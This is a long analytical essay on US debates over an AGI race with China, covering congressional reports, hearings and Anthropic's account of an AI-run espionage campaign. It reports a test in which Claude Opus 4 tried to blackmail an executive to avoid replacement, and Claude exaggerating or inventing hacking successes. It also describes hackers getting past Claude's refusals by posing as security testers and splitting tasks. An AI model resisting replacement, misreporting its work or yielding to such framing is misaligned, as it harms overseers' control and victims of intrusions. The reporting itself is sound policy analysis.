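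Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The report mentions a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI as "a closed model" when it is a company. The same reader thought such errors were irrelevant, since a person can understand very little of the technology and still see that AGI would be enormously important. Lovely replied that a body whose top recommendation was an arms race should have had someone check the draft. The errors are a reason to doubt the commission's judgement on technical questions, such as how soon AGI might arrive or how long a lead would last. They are much less of a reason to doubt its judgement of Chinese intentions, on which the commissioners had more expertise.

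His historical warning was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The Manhattan Project is arguably a closer parallel. Fear of a German bomb did much to start it, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near having one. A supporter of the commission can say that the precaution was right given what people knew in 1942, while a critic can say that the programme went on to help start a real race with the Soviet Union.

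Lovely's reader also pointed out that the United States won the race for the bomb, but the Soviet Union soon had one too, with the help of stolen American secrets. The first Soviet test came in 1949, four years after the first American one. A lead in AGI might be shorter, since a thief could copy a model's parameters and would not have to build uranium plants to use them. The reader thought China was probably not racing yet but could start in response to American calls for a race.

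### Whether China is racing to AGI

Helberg could have meant that the Chinese government was aiming for AGI or that Chinese companies were. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is quite different for the two claims.

Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published in March 2026, describes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, as exceptions in an industry that talks about AGI less than the American industry does. Most Chinese developers compete to make models cheaper to run, to get people to use them, and to build AI into physical products such as robots and cars.

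Kyle Chan, who wrote that analysis, presented it to the House select committee on China in April 2026. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), is the most direct statement against the premise: "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI". He said they wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care, research and government services, citing the 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative.

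Chan inferred the government's goal from its published programmes, but a government could pursue AGI without announcing it. Some public evidence also counts against him, because the two Beijing institutes that Lin had described to the commissioners name AGI as their goal. The state probably pays for some AGI research while putting most of its effort into using AI widely.

The spending figures support the same conclusion. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned $650 billion for 2026. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Lin had some incentive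 to emphasize a gap that would explain why his team was behind, but the difference in spending makes his claim believable. Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones. If only computing power and AGI mattered, he said, "the United States would hold the decisive advantage".

These numbers are also evidence against a secret crash programme, though they don't rule one out. Training the largest models takes huge quantities of chips and electricity. China is short of advanced chips, and a hidden project would have to take them from companies that are already complaining about the shortage.

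David Lin, who had warned the commissioners a year earlier, argued in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) that market forces drive Chinese AI just as much as state planning does, though Washington has largely treated it as a product of state planning. He described about 5,100 AI firms that poach one another's researchers and cut prices until nobody makes money. ByteDance lowered the price of one model by 99 per cent in May 2024, and its rivals followed within days. More than 30 provincial governments back competing champions, and Anhui province, in its own plan, gives competition with other regions as the reason for its investments.

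Other writers give the state a larger role. An article in American Affairs described a government that closely regulates algorithms but pays for data centres, vouchers for computing time, industry funds and start-up incubators. Most of this support would help build AGI, but all of it would also help bring AI into factories and hospitals, so it doesn't show which goal Beijing has. Lin himself noted that Beijing has the legal power to make companies do what it wants. A supporter of the commission could therefore argue that the state would soon control any AGI DeepSeek built, whatever the state had planned. This is the best defence of the commission's premise, but it changes the threat from a government race to a company's success, which American officials might delay with export controls.

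Chan did find one "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, in semiconductors, where the country is trying to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home. Chinese-made AI chips took about 41 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. In Chan's account the effort is decades old, but American export controls, first on Huawei and then on advanced chips and the machines that make them, accelerated it. This gives some support to the fear that an American AGI project would provoke a Chinese one, since Beijing reacted to American pressure with a national mobilisation. The parallel is loose, however, because export controls restricted China's access to technology and an American AGI project would not.

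Chan said only in general terms that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for cyber attack and defence. He described no plan to dominate networks with AGI. He warned about AI-enhanced cyber attacks by criminals and smaller states, and suggested that the two governments consider common safety protocols and channels for sharing information about suspicious use. His main advice was to spend on energy, open models and computing power for university researchers.

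If Helberg was right that the gains go to whoever exploits a technology first, China's emphasis on adoption may be a bigger challenge than AGI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, a podcast page from June 2026, describes the United States as leading in software and in models that act as agents, and China as leading in physical AI. A crash programme for AGI would strengthen the United States where it is already ahead.

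### The House task force

Less than a month later, on 17 December 2024, the House Task Force on AI released a very different report, after most of a year's work by 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) described 273 pages of guidance and proposals about the global race for leadership in AI innovation. The task force also believed in a race, but mostly a commercial one, and none of its 89 recommendations was for a national programme to build AGI.

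The House task force's cyber advice was defensive. Its members wanted better security for federal computer systems, including the AI systems that agencies use. They found that adversaries were adopting AI for military purposes, but they did not conclude that the first country to build AGI would dominate everyone else's networks. Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries spoke of guardrails to stop "bad actors" from exploiting the technology, and that term covers criminals as well as governments (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024).

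The task force also found little evidence so far for restricting open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that AI will be the next atomic bomb. It proposed continuing to monitor the risks and focusing on demonstrable harms.

The House task force consulted more than a hundred experts and officials, a broader base than the U.S.-China commission had for its few lines on AGI. That breadth does not prove any single finding, and a bipartisan committee tends to drop whatever either party dislikes. House leaders had also asked the task force for advice on regulation and innovation across the economy, while Congress had told the commission to look for threats from China. After both reports, the House had a call for an AGI race from one bipartisan body and a case for gradual lawmaking from another.

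### What Congress and the White House did

The commission had asked for long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a top defence priority rating for their supplies. Two measures from late 2025 resemble parts of its advice but include neither the contracts and funding nor the priority rating.

| | Commission's call (2024) | Genesis Mission (2025) | AI Futures Steering Committee (2025) |
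|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Race to AGI and acquire it | Faster scientific research with AI | Defence policy for advanced AI, and study of rivals |
| Run by | Executive branch, through companies | Energy Department | Senior defence officials |
| AGI in the text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Commission in the text | n/a | No | No |

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he wrote that America was in a race for technology dominance and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". This comparison resembles the commission's advice but does not show that the president adopted it.

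The rest of the order is about science. Trump told the energy secretary to build a platform of supercomputers, federal datasets and AI models that would test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gave the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science. The order mentions cybersecurity only as protection for the platform and its data. It created no new money, and much of the work depended on Congress providing funds.

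The shared phrase "Manhattan Project" is poor evidence that the commission influenced the Genesis Mission. Officials also compared the mission with the Apollo programme, according to McKenzie (2025), *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. By then the commission was part of what CSIS called a "growing chorus" in favour of a second Manhattan Project. The mission has more in common with the 2021 proposal for a national research infrastructure than with a plan to build AGI.

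The steering committee is a closer match because it is at least about AGI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed it on 31 July 2025 in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress Docket's summary of the bill, *S. 2604*, lists the same deadline and co-chairs as the later law, and largely the same members. Negotiators from the two chambers put a version into the annual defence bill, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported on 8 December. The defence bill became law ten days later, with the committee under a broader name.

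The commission could plausibly have influenced the bill. Commissioners were circulating their report among lawmakers in early 2025. Kuiken had also worked for Schumer, and Rounds was one of three senators who had joined Schumer in drafting a Senate plan for AI policy in 2024. But this evidence is circumstantial, and senators had been discussing AGI for some time. In the ChinaTalk interview, Kuiken readily credited the commission with the idea for a biotechnology bill, but on AGI he claimed only to have been early.

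Congress gave the steering committee a much smaller job than the commission wanted. Under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair a group of senior officials who must meet at least every three months. The officials have to forecast how AI will develop, write policy for using systems more advanced than any that exist, and work out how commanders could override those systems, but they have no mandate to build anything. The law doesn't define AGI, so the officials must decide what counts as AGI in their forecasts.

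The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the section under the part of the act called "Cyberspace-Related Matters". The placement is mostly organisational, because the section's text never mentions cyber operations. But it requires the officials to analyse how adversaries might use advanced AI against the United States, which would naturally include hacking, and to prepare defences.

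Other parts of the act deal with the AI that exists now. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, counted nearly two dozen provisions on the subject, many meant to speed up adoption by the Defence Department. According to Lawfare, another provision requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Such protection would help prolong an American lead, and it would be useful whether or not China is racing.

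Lawmakers were more careful than Helberg about Chinese intentions. The steering committee must assess the paths that adversaries might take with AI, "including any pursuit or development" of AGI, which leaves open whether any adversary is doing so. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. It would give the Defence Department's own view of Helberg's claim more than two years after he made it.

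## Two hearings in 2025 on advanced AI as a strategic weapon

On 25 March 2025, four months before he proposed the AGI steering committee, Senator Mike Rounds chaired a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. Jim Mitre, who directs work on global and emerging risks at the think tank RAND, testified that AGI might make a crippling first strike in cyberspace possible. The U.S.-China commissioners had described no such advantage when they defended their AGI programme in interviews. On 25 June the House Select Committee on China held a hearing on the AI race called "Algorithms and Authoritarians". Nobody had yet disclosed an intrusion that AI ran largely by itself, so the witnesses at both hearings relied on forecasts and laboratory tests.

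### Mitre's "wonder weapon"

According to the official record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), only two senators came to the 58-minute open session: Rounds, the Republican chairman, and Jacky Rosen of Nevada, the senior Democrat. The subcommittee had just held a closed session with US Cyber Command, the Defence Department's AI office and its advanced research agency, so the senators may have known more about cyber operations than they could discuss in public.

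Rounds wanted to hear how AI could help the department build offensive and defensive cyber tools and "gain an enduring advantage in cyberspace". This comes close to naming AI-enabled cyber dominance as a goal. He cited DeepSeek's new model as evidence of urgency and warned that the United States would be the one catching up unless it acted soon.

Mitre asked the senators to imagine that a leading company had announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. He said this could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, but did not say which side would gain. Such a model could help attackers find vulnerabilities or help defenders fix them.

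He then set out five problems that AGI would pose for national security. The one that drew attention was that AGI might bring a "significant first-mover advantage via the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". His example was a system so good at exploiting flaws in an enemy's defences that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack.

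A "splendid first strike" was Cold War jargon for a nuclear attack that would destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before it could launch them. Mitre's version is much weaker and would not disarm the enemy, because a country that could no longer hack back would still have its missiles, aircraft and submarines. He said that such an advantage "could disrupt the military balance of power in key theaters", which would be serious in a war over Taiwan, for example, but the enemy could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. People who recognise the phrase could easily think he was claiming more.

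Mitre gave no probability for any of this, so a senator couldn't have told whether he had 2 per cent in mind or 40. He called the emergence of AGI "plausible" and its pace "uncertain and hotly debated", and said only that AGI "might" enable the weapon. The testimony drew on a paper that he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had published in February. The Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk by the RAND researchers, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, said that a "cloud of uncertainty" hangs over the path to AGI, a description that fits the testimony just as well.

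In his written testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) cited no separate source for the wonder weapon. His notes cited a magazine article for the debate about AGI's pace, a 2010 book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz on how military power spreads, and earlier Senate testimony by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on loss of control. Mitre presented the wonder weapon as a scenario and offered no results from tests of AI against a defended network.

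Mitre said the history of military innovation suggests that being able to adopt a new technology matters more than being first to a breakthrough, a point Horowitz's book supports. If that pattern holds for AGI, a country that developed it second but used it across its armed forces could gain the advantage. This weakens the argument about a wonder weapon, and Mitre did not say how the two ideas fit together. They are compatible if a wonder weapon would be a rare exception to the pattern, but that rarity is a reason to think one is unlikely.

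His only statement about China's intent was that leading laboratories in the United States, China and elsewhere were "in hot pursuit of AGI". He gave no source for this claim about laboratories, and he did not describe a Chinese state programme or plan for a first strike.

His other problems included novices using AGI to write dangerous malware, and an AGI that escapes human control and acts on its own across cyberspace. The last was that racing towards AGI could cause a war. States would act on what they believed about a rival's progress, he said, and a mistaken belief could prompt a pre-emptive attack, as people feared during the Cold War. By that reasoning, the wonder weapon is dangerous even if nobody ever builds one, because a government convinced that its rival was months away from a splendid cyber strike would have a motive to attack first.

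### What Mitre advised, and what the senators asked

Rounds put it to Mitre that the country couldn't slow down, because competitors would "clearly outpace us", and asked how to go on without losing sight of the dangers. Mitre "wholeheartedly" agreed that America should stay at the forefront. He never mentioned a crash programme, for or against. He advised the government to do three things:

- understand the current state of the technology, which private companies develop, so that officials are not caught by surprise
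- look for military uses by experimenting with AI on suitable networks, with enough computing power and with the people who would operate it
- make plans in advance for contingencies, such as losing control of an AI system or finding that China had got ahead

These steps would cost little compared with a national programme, and they make sense even if the wonder weapon is very unlikely. In that respect, his advice follows from his evidence better than a call for a crash programme would have. But Mitre included "potential pathways to wonder weapon" in the search for uses, and an American search for such a pathway would look to officials in Beijing much like the race he had warned about.

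Asked later what the Defence Department was missing, he said that it paid too little attention to what AI might be able to do in two to five years. He also said that officials and companies had no regular forum, and in particular no classified one, for discussing AI's progress. The forecasting and planning that Congress later assigned to Rounds's steering committee are much closer to Mitre's advice than to the Manhattan Project the commission proposed, though this doesn't prove that Rounds took the idea from him.

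The other two witnesses sold AI to governments. Dan Tadross, head of public sector at Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems, said China led on data, the United States led on computing power, and the two were tied on algorithms. He said China had spent at least $1.2 billion on labelling data in the previous year, while the US government had spent less than $100 million. He also said the Chinese armed forces had issued 81 contracts with language-model companies in the first half of 2024. He wanted the Pentagon to build a shared store of usable data and, within five years, to adopt "agentic warfare", in which AI agents do much of a commander's staff work under human supervision.

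Scale clearly stood to benefit from that advice, and was already building such a system for two US commands. The 81 contracts, if the figure is right, are decent evidence that China's military is buying AI, but they don't show what it wants the AI for.

David Ferris of Cohere, which builds AI models for governments and businesses, was the only industry witness to discuss hacking at length. He said that other countries were using AI to automate attempted intrusions, write more convincing phishing messages and make deepfakes, and that the Defence Department had to use AI for attack and defence to keep up. This is the familiar, weaker claim that AI helps attackers in general. Ferris also argued that small specialised models can often outperform large general ones and can run on a laptop. Cohere sells such models, but if he was right, the Pentagon can meet many of its needs without being first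 to AGI.

Most of the questions were about other subjects. Rosen asked about guardrails, tests of AI models, electricity for data centres and training for workers. Rounds asked about unused military data, drones that chose their own targets in the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and how closely people should supervise autonomous weapons. Ferris asked for easier purchasing rules, including an increase in the $250,000 limit on what officials could buy without competition. Neither senator asked Mitre how likely a cyber first strike was, whether China was seeking one, or how to defend against it.

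Trade press coverage of the session carried much the same message. *Senate panel sees opportunity for accelerating use of artificial intelligence* (Weber, 2025) reported legislative options to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI against Chinese cyberattacks, including new purchasing rules and Tadross's "implementation-first" approach.

### Three witnesses on the race

The House hearing drew more members and started from a firmer position. A week beforehand, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) announced it as a hearing on the "AI Arms Race". The transcript, the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members present. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican in the chair, began by declaring "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat,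 played a clip from the film *The Matrix* to illustrate AGI escaping human control, and said, without giving a source, that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI".

Mark Beall came closest to the argument about cyber power. He had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In his written statement, Beall (2025) argued that the United States and China were in two races. America could win the first, a familiar contest for economic and military advantage. The second, towards artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), "cannot be won – only survived". He said that superintelligent systems could destroy electrical grids, create incurable viruses and "empty every bank account in the world".

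Two of those three disasters would probably come through computer networks, but Beall thought superintelligence would be a danger if any nation developed it under current conditions, and a worse one if the nation were hostile, rather than an advantage for whoever built it. He therefore wanted a classified programme to test AI for loss of control and use as a weapon, and a narrow dialogue with Beijing, perhaps leading to a treaty if each side could verify what the other was doing. He still wanted the US to compete hard in the ordinary AI race, and called for deregulation, faster military adoption and tighter limits on Chinese access to American chips.

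The written statement has no notes or sources. As evidence of China's intent, Beall described seeing a popular book on machine learning, *The Master Algorithm*, on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during a New Year speech in 2018, when Beall was working in the Pentagon. He called it "a very clear sign" that Chinese leaders took AI seriously. It may have been, but it is very weak evidence of whether they want superintelligence, let alone of what they would do with it.

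Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at the AI company Anthropic, was surer of the timing. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) predicted that companies could build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. He thought America could win the race to build it, but called winning "necessary but not sufficient" because the systems also had to be safe. He described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests.

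Clark also presented the only measurements of hacking ability at either hearing. Anthropic had tested two versions of DeepSeek's R1 on "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a person or program finds and exploits software flaws in a controlled environment. On one hard challenge, the January version never succeeded and the May version succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. The May version still solved a set of ten hard challenges about 20 per cent less often than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and an Anthropic model from the previous October beat it on six of the ten. On some of its national-security tests, Anthropic judged both versions of R1 to be about six months behind the American frontier when they were released.

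This is useful evidence on whether a lead would last, and a gap of six months doesn't obviously favour a race. Clark wanted export controls on chips to produce an "enduring advantage", so he presumably expected the gap to grow. The best support for that was another test, in which each model had to speed up the training of a different AI system. R1's May version achieved a median improvement of 8.5 per cent, compared with 200 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 400 per cent for an experienced human engineer. Such a difference between the models could help the leader pull further ahead, although both fell well short of the human.

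Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, had designed and run all of these tests. Its models were also in use across the US intelligence agencies, and Clark urged those agencies to adopt AI faster. He argued for keeping the tests private so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. That is sensible, but it makes his figures harder for outsiders to check. He suggested that the government run such tests.

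Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, said the least about the technology. In *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (Mahnken, 2025), he called it "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop or what its adoption would mean, and he made no claim about cyber superiority or superintelligence. He thought the United States could fail by slowing down out of fear or by carelessly letting China take its inventions and data. He saw the competition as a long one in which the United States had to sustain an advantage.

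The three agreed on restricting China's access to American technology but differed widely on other points. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether safety would cost speed. Clark said he had seen no trade-off so far, because safe products sell better, as cars with airbags do. Mahnken said it "Absolutely" would. He worried that Americans would hamper themselves by worrying about risks, and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. On talks with Beijing, Mahnken thought agreed norms were still far off and wanted the United States to lead its allies towards a democratic approach, while Beall wanted to prepare for limited talks. Clark's forecast of 18 months or so is also hard to reconcile with Mahnken's view that nobody can predict AI's course.

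None of them claimed that AI would give one country lasting superiority in cyberspace, or asked for a government crash programme. But Ritchie Torres, a Democratic member from New York, said the United States should pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" because the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. He did not say how it would get that power. Clark replied that the comparison was partly "a dis-analogy", since private companies had developed the most advanced AI. He still thought the government should copy the wartime project by keeping the key resources, energy and computing power, in the United States. Torres then turned to the loss of tax credits for clean energy.

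### From "could" to "is"

Much of the testimony was conditional. Some members and reporters kept the conditions, and others dropped or changed them.

| Witness | Later version |
|---|---|
| Mitre: AGI "might" enable a wonder weapon | The Washington Times: lawmakers "need to prepare for the sudden emergence" of such weapons |
| Beall: if "any Nation" develops superintelligence, "we could be facing a crisis" | Johnson: if "we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis" |
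| Beall: chip smuggling is "perhaps one of the most critical national security issues of our time" | Johnson: this is "the most important national security challenge of our time" |
| Beall: a "theoretical technology that could come about in the next several years" | Jill Tokuda: "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now" |
| Clark: the Manhattan Project comparison is partly "a dis-analogy" | Zach Nunn: the panel had highlighted that AI is "the Manhattan Project of our generation" |

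Johnson kept the word "could" when he repeated Beall's warning, but he changed the condition. Beall had warned that a crisis could follow if any country, including the United States, built superintelligence. In Johnson's version, it could follow only if the United States lost the race. Johnson concluded, "We have got to win," although Beall had written that the race could only be survived. Beall had made this misreading easier when he spoke, by leaving out that line and softening "existential crisis" to "crisis".

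Nunn, an Iowa Republican, attributed the Manhattan Project comparison to the whole panel, and nobody corrected him, although Clark was the only witness to discuss it and had objected to part of it.

The Washington Times (2025) is a milder case, since it went on to quote Mitre's "might" in full. It attributed the warning to RAND, although Mitre said in his written testimony that the opinions were his alone. He had invited the confusion by telling senators what "our work" at RAND had revealed. RAND's edited video transcript keeps his reference to the wonder weapon and his "might", but omits his sentence about adoption mattering more than being first. Anyone who read only that transcript would have missed the main reason he gave for doubting the value of a breakthrough.

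*The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, quotes a letter that Moolenaar sent to the Commerce Department two days after the hearing. He wrote that AI "may soon" remove the need for trained experts to make weapons of mass destruction and could let terrorists obtain instructions for bioweapons. In the same paragraph, he wrote that these risks "are no longer hypothetical; they are present now and growing." Clark's testimony partly supported him. Anthropic had found that R1 rarely refused questions about biological weapons, but also that the May version scored only about 22 out of 100 on tests related to pandemic pathogens, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80.

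The letter's framework is about controlling computing power, and none of its eight parts depends on cyber dominance. Moolenaar wanted chipmakers to verify where their advanced chips were, companies to train all frontier models in the United States, and no more than 49 per cent of advanced American computing capacity to be overseas. Cold War language surrounds these measures, but they follow reasonably well from a concern about theft and smuggling.

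### What a hearing can establish

That framework can't have originated at the hearing, because Moolenaar had first announced his policy earlier in June at an exhibition run by SCSP. On the day of the hearing, he and Krishnamoorthi also introduced a bill to keep federal agencies from using AI made by companies tied to China and other adversaries. According to MeriTalk, the bill would allow exceptions only with approval from Congress and the White House budget office. Krishnamoorthi announced it before any witness had spoken. Members commonly use hearings to build support for what they already want to do, which is not improper, but it means that a proposal announced at a hearing need not rest on the testimony.

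The choice of witnesses also shapes what gets said at a hearing. At the open Senate session, two of the three witnesses worked for companies that wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI, and none was there to argue that defenders might gain as much from AI as attackers. The House committee invited a strategist, an advocate and an AI company executive, but no specialist on China's AI industry. Such a specialist could have questioned Krishnamoorthi's "all-out push", as Kyle Chan in effect did before the same committee the following year.

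Time also limited the discussion. Fourteen members questioned three witnesses in a House hearing that lasted an hour and 40 minutes, including opening statements. When Mahnken began to explain why international norms for AI were so far off, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, interrupted because time was short. Moulton and Tokuda both ran out of time and asked for written answers. Tokuda's question, one of the best of the day, was whether China or Russia might lose control of its own AI, with consequences for everyone else no matter how careful America had been.

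The only direct question about an AI-enabled cyberattack at the House hearing went unanswered. Nunn told Mahnken that China had tested a system able to generate 10,000 battle plans in under a minute, and that the Chinese company Zhipu wanted to lock its technology into emerging markets. He said "one can only assume" from this that China was preparing a larger AI-enabled operation, and asked whether the United States was ready for an AI-accelerated cyberattack. Neither example involved hacking, and a faster planning tool is weak evidence of a planned attack. Mahnken did not challenge the inference. He said that he worried less that Chinese leaders were right about AI than that they might "delude themselves" into a war they could not win. His thoughtful reply was close to Mitre's point about mistaken beliefs, but it did not address American cyber defences. Nunn said he agreed and went on to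 describe a bill of his own.

In a trial, an opposing lawyer would have asked Beall how an AI system could reach enough separate power grids to destroy them all, Clark how closely his tests resemble an attack on a defended network, and Mitre what odds he would give the wonder weapon he described. Members of Congress rarely question witnesses this way. They have about five minutes each and often more than one subject to cover. The select committee's rules call for an oath, but the transcript contains no swearing-in.

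A hearing is good evidence of what people were willing to say in public, and sometimes of what members had begun to take seriously. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford calling the House hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark about the blackmail experiment and about AI models that could behave well for months and then change. Witnesses can also put claims on the record that others can check later, such as Clark's date for powerful AI. The most useful material is often in the written statements. Clark's test results were in an addendum, and nobody mentioned the hacking scores aloud.

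Neither hearing addressed whether the hope of a decisive first-mover advantage justifies an all-out race, the question Mitre's testimony raised most sharply. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which RAND published in April 2026, argued that a race driven by that hope would itself pose serious risks to American security. It drew on how the superpowers steadied their nuclear rivalry and proposed making the AI ecosystem more resilient in order to deter conflict without holding back American progress. The logic resembles that of a submarine fleet that can survive a first strike. If a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough, coming second would be less dangerous, and both sides would have less reason to rush.

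## Congress after AI systems began to carry out intrusions

In November 2025, less than five months after the House hearing on the AI race, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its model Claude to break into real networks, and blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Members of Congress who argued that AI would strengthen cyber operations had until then relied on forecasts and laboratory tests, and could now cite an actual intrusion.

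### What Anthropic saw

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed the operation in mid-September. The hackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude is trained to refuse such work, but the hackers got around this by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests and splitting the work into small tasks that each looked harmless.

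Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical work" without help. It based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. People still chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and decided which data to take. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, for instance claiming to have passwords that did not work. The hackers had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

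This is much better evidence than a forecast, because Anthropic was describing events on its own systems. But it could see only what the hackers did through Claude, and it named no victims who could confirm the account. The November document gives no evidence for blaming China. A month later, in testimony to Congress, Anthropic cited the network the hackers used to hide themselves, a list of targets that fitted known Chinese interests, and operators who kept Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. The network evidence is probably stronger than the office hours, which anyone can fake, but the company described it only in general terms.

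The hackers wrote little malware and relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available security tools. Anthropic concluded that the method could spread quickly and that less experienced groups might soon attempt attacks on this scale. That strengthens the premise that AI helps attackers, but it also makes it less likely that one country could keep the advantage to itself.

### The December 2025 hearing

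The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Anthropic on 26 November, citing an "urgent need" to understand how others could misuse AI and cloud systems against the United States. It wanted the chief executives of Anthropic and Google Cloud to testify, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). The companies instead sent Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, and Royal Hansen, a Google vice president for security. They appeared on 17 December with Eddy Zervigon of Quantum XChange, which prepares systems for quantum threats, and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor. All four testified under oath, according to the transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

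Graham repeated the main figures and added a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under a single human operator. Speaking to the members, he applied the 80 to 90 per cent figure to "the work that previously required humans to do", a slightly broader claim than the one about tactical work. In his written statement, he acknowledged that the hackers had used no fundamentally new techniques and that people still had to make decisions along the way. Josh Brecheen, the Oklahoma Republican who co-chaired the hearing, said such campaigns could now run "with little to no human interaction".

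Hansen said Google had found malware that, while running, used language models to rewrite its own code or hide from detection. He called this "still nascent". He wrote in his statement that attackers were "experimenting with" such malware in live operations, but said when he spoke that they were "deploying" it.

Coates cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. He also cited Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, which found that organisations took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in the devices at the edge of their networks, while criminals could start mass attacks on known, listed flaws in a median of five days. Organisations were therefore already far too slow before AI made much difference. Faster attackers make the gap worse, and the most direct answer is faster repair.

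Much of the advice was about defence. Graham made three requests:

- government testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities, with a permanent legal basis for the Commerce Department centre that already did this by voluntary agreement
- better channels for AI companies and the government to warn each other about misuse
- more effort by industry to put AI tools into the hands of defenders

The first of these is a mild form of regulation, and Graham also favoured "light-touch" rules requiring the largest developers to disclose their safety testing. Hansen said one of Google's own tools had found a flaw that attackers were planning to use, in time for Google to report it for repair. He thought AI might finally reverse the old imbalance in which a defender must stop every attack but an attacker needs only one to succeed. If he is right, better AI could reduce the leader's power to attack as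 well as increase it.

Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who was chairing, treated the subject as an arms race. He said the nuclear competition with Russia had levelled off once both sides had enough weapons to destroy everyone, but that with AI "there is no horizon". When he asked about gaps in American defences, Graham repeated his requests for testing, shared warnings and tools for defenders.

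### A new argument for the lead

Graham argued for American leadership on grounds that neither the commissioners nor the earlier witnesses had raised. He said that the Chinese hackers used an American model because American models were the best, and that American models were the best because export controls had kept advanced chips from China. In his account, Anthropic could catch the hackers because they had to use its model. If China had enough chips to build equally good models, he wrote, its hackers would use those instead, without American safeguards, and "We simply won't see the attacks coming."

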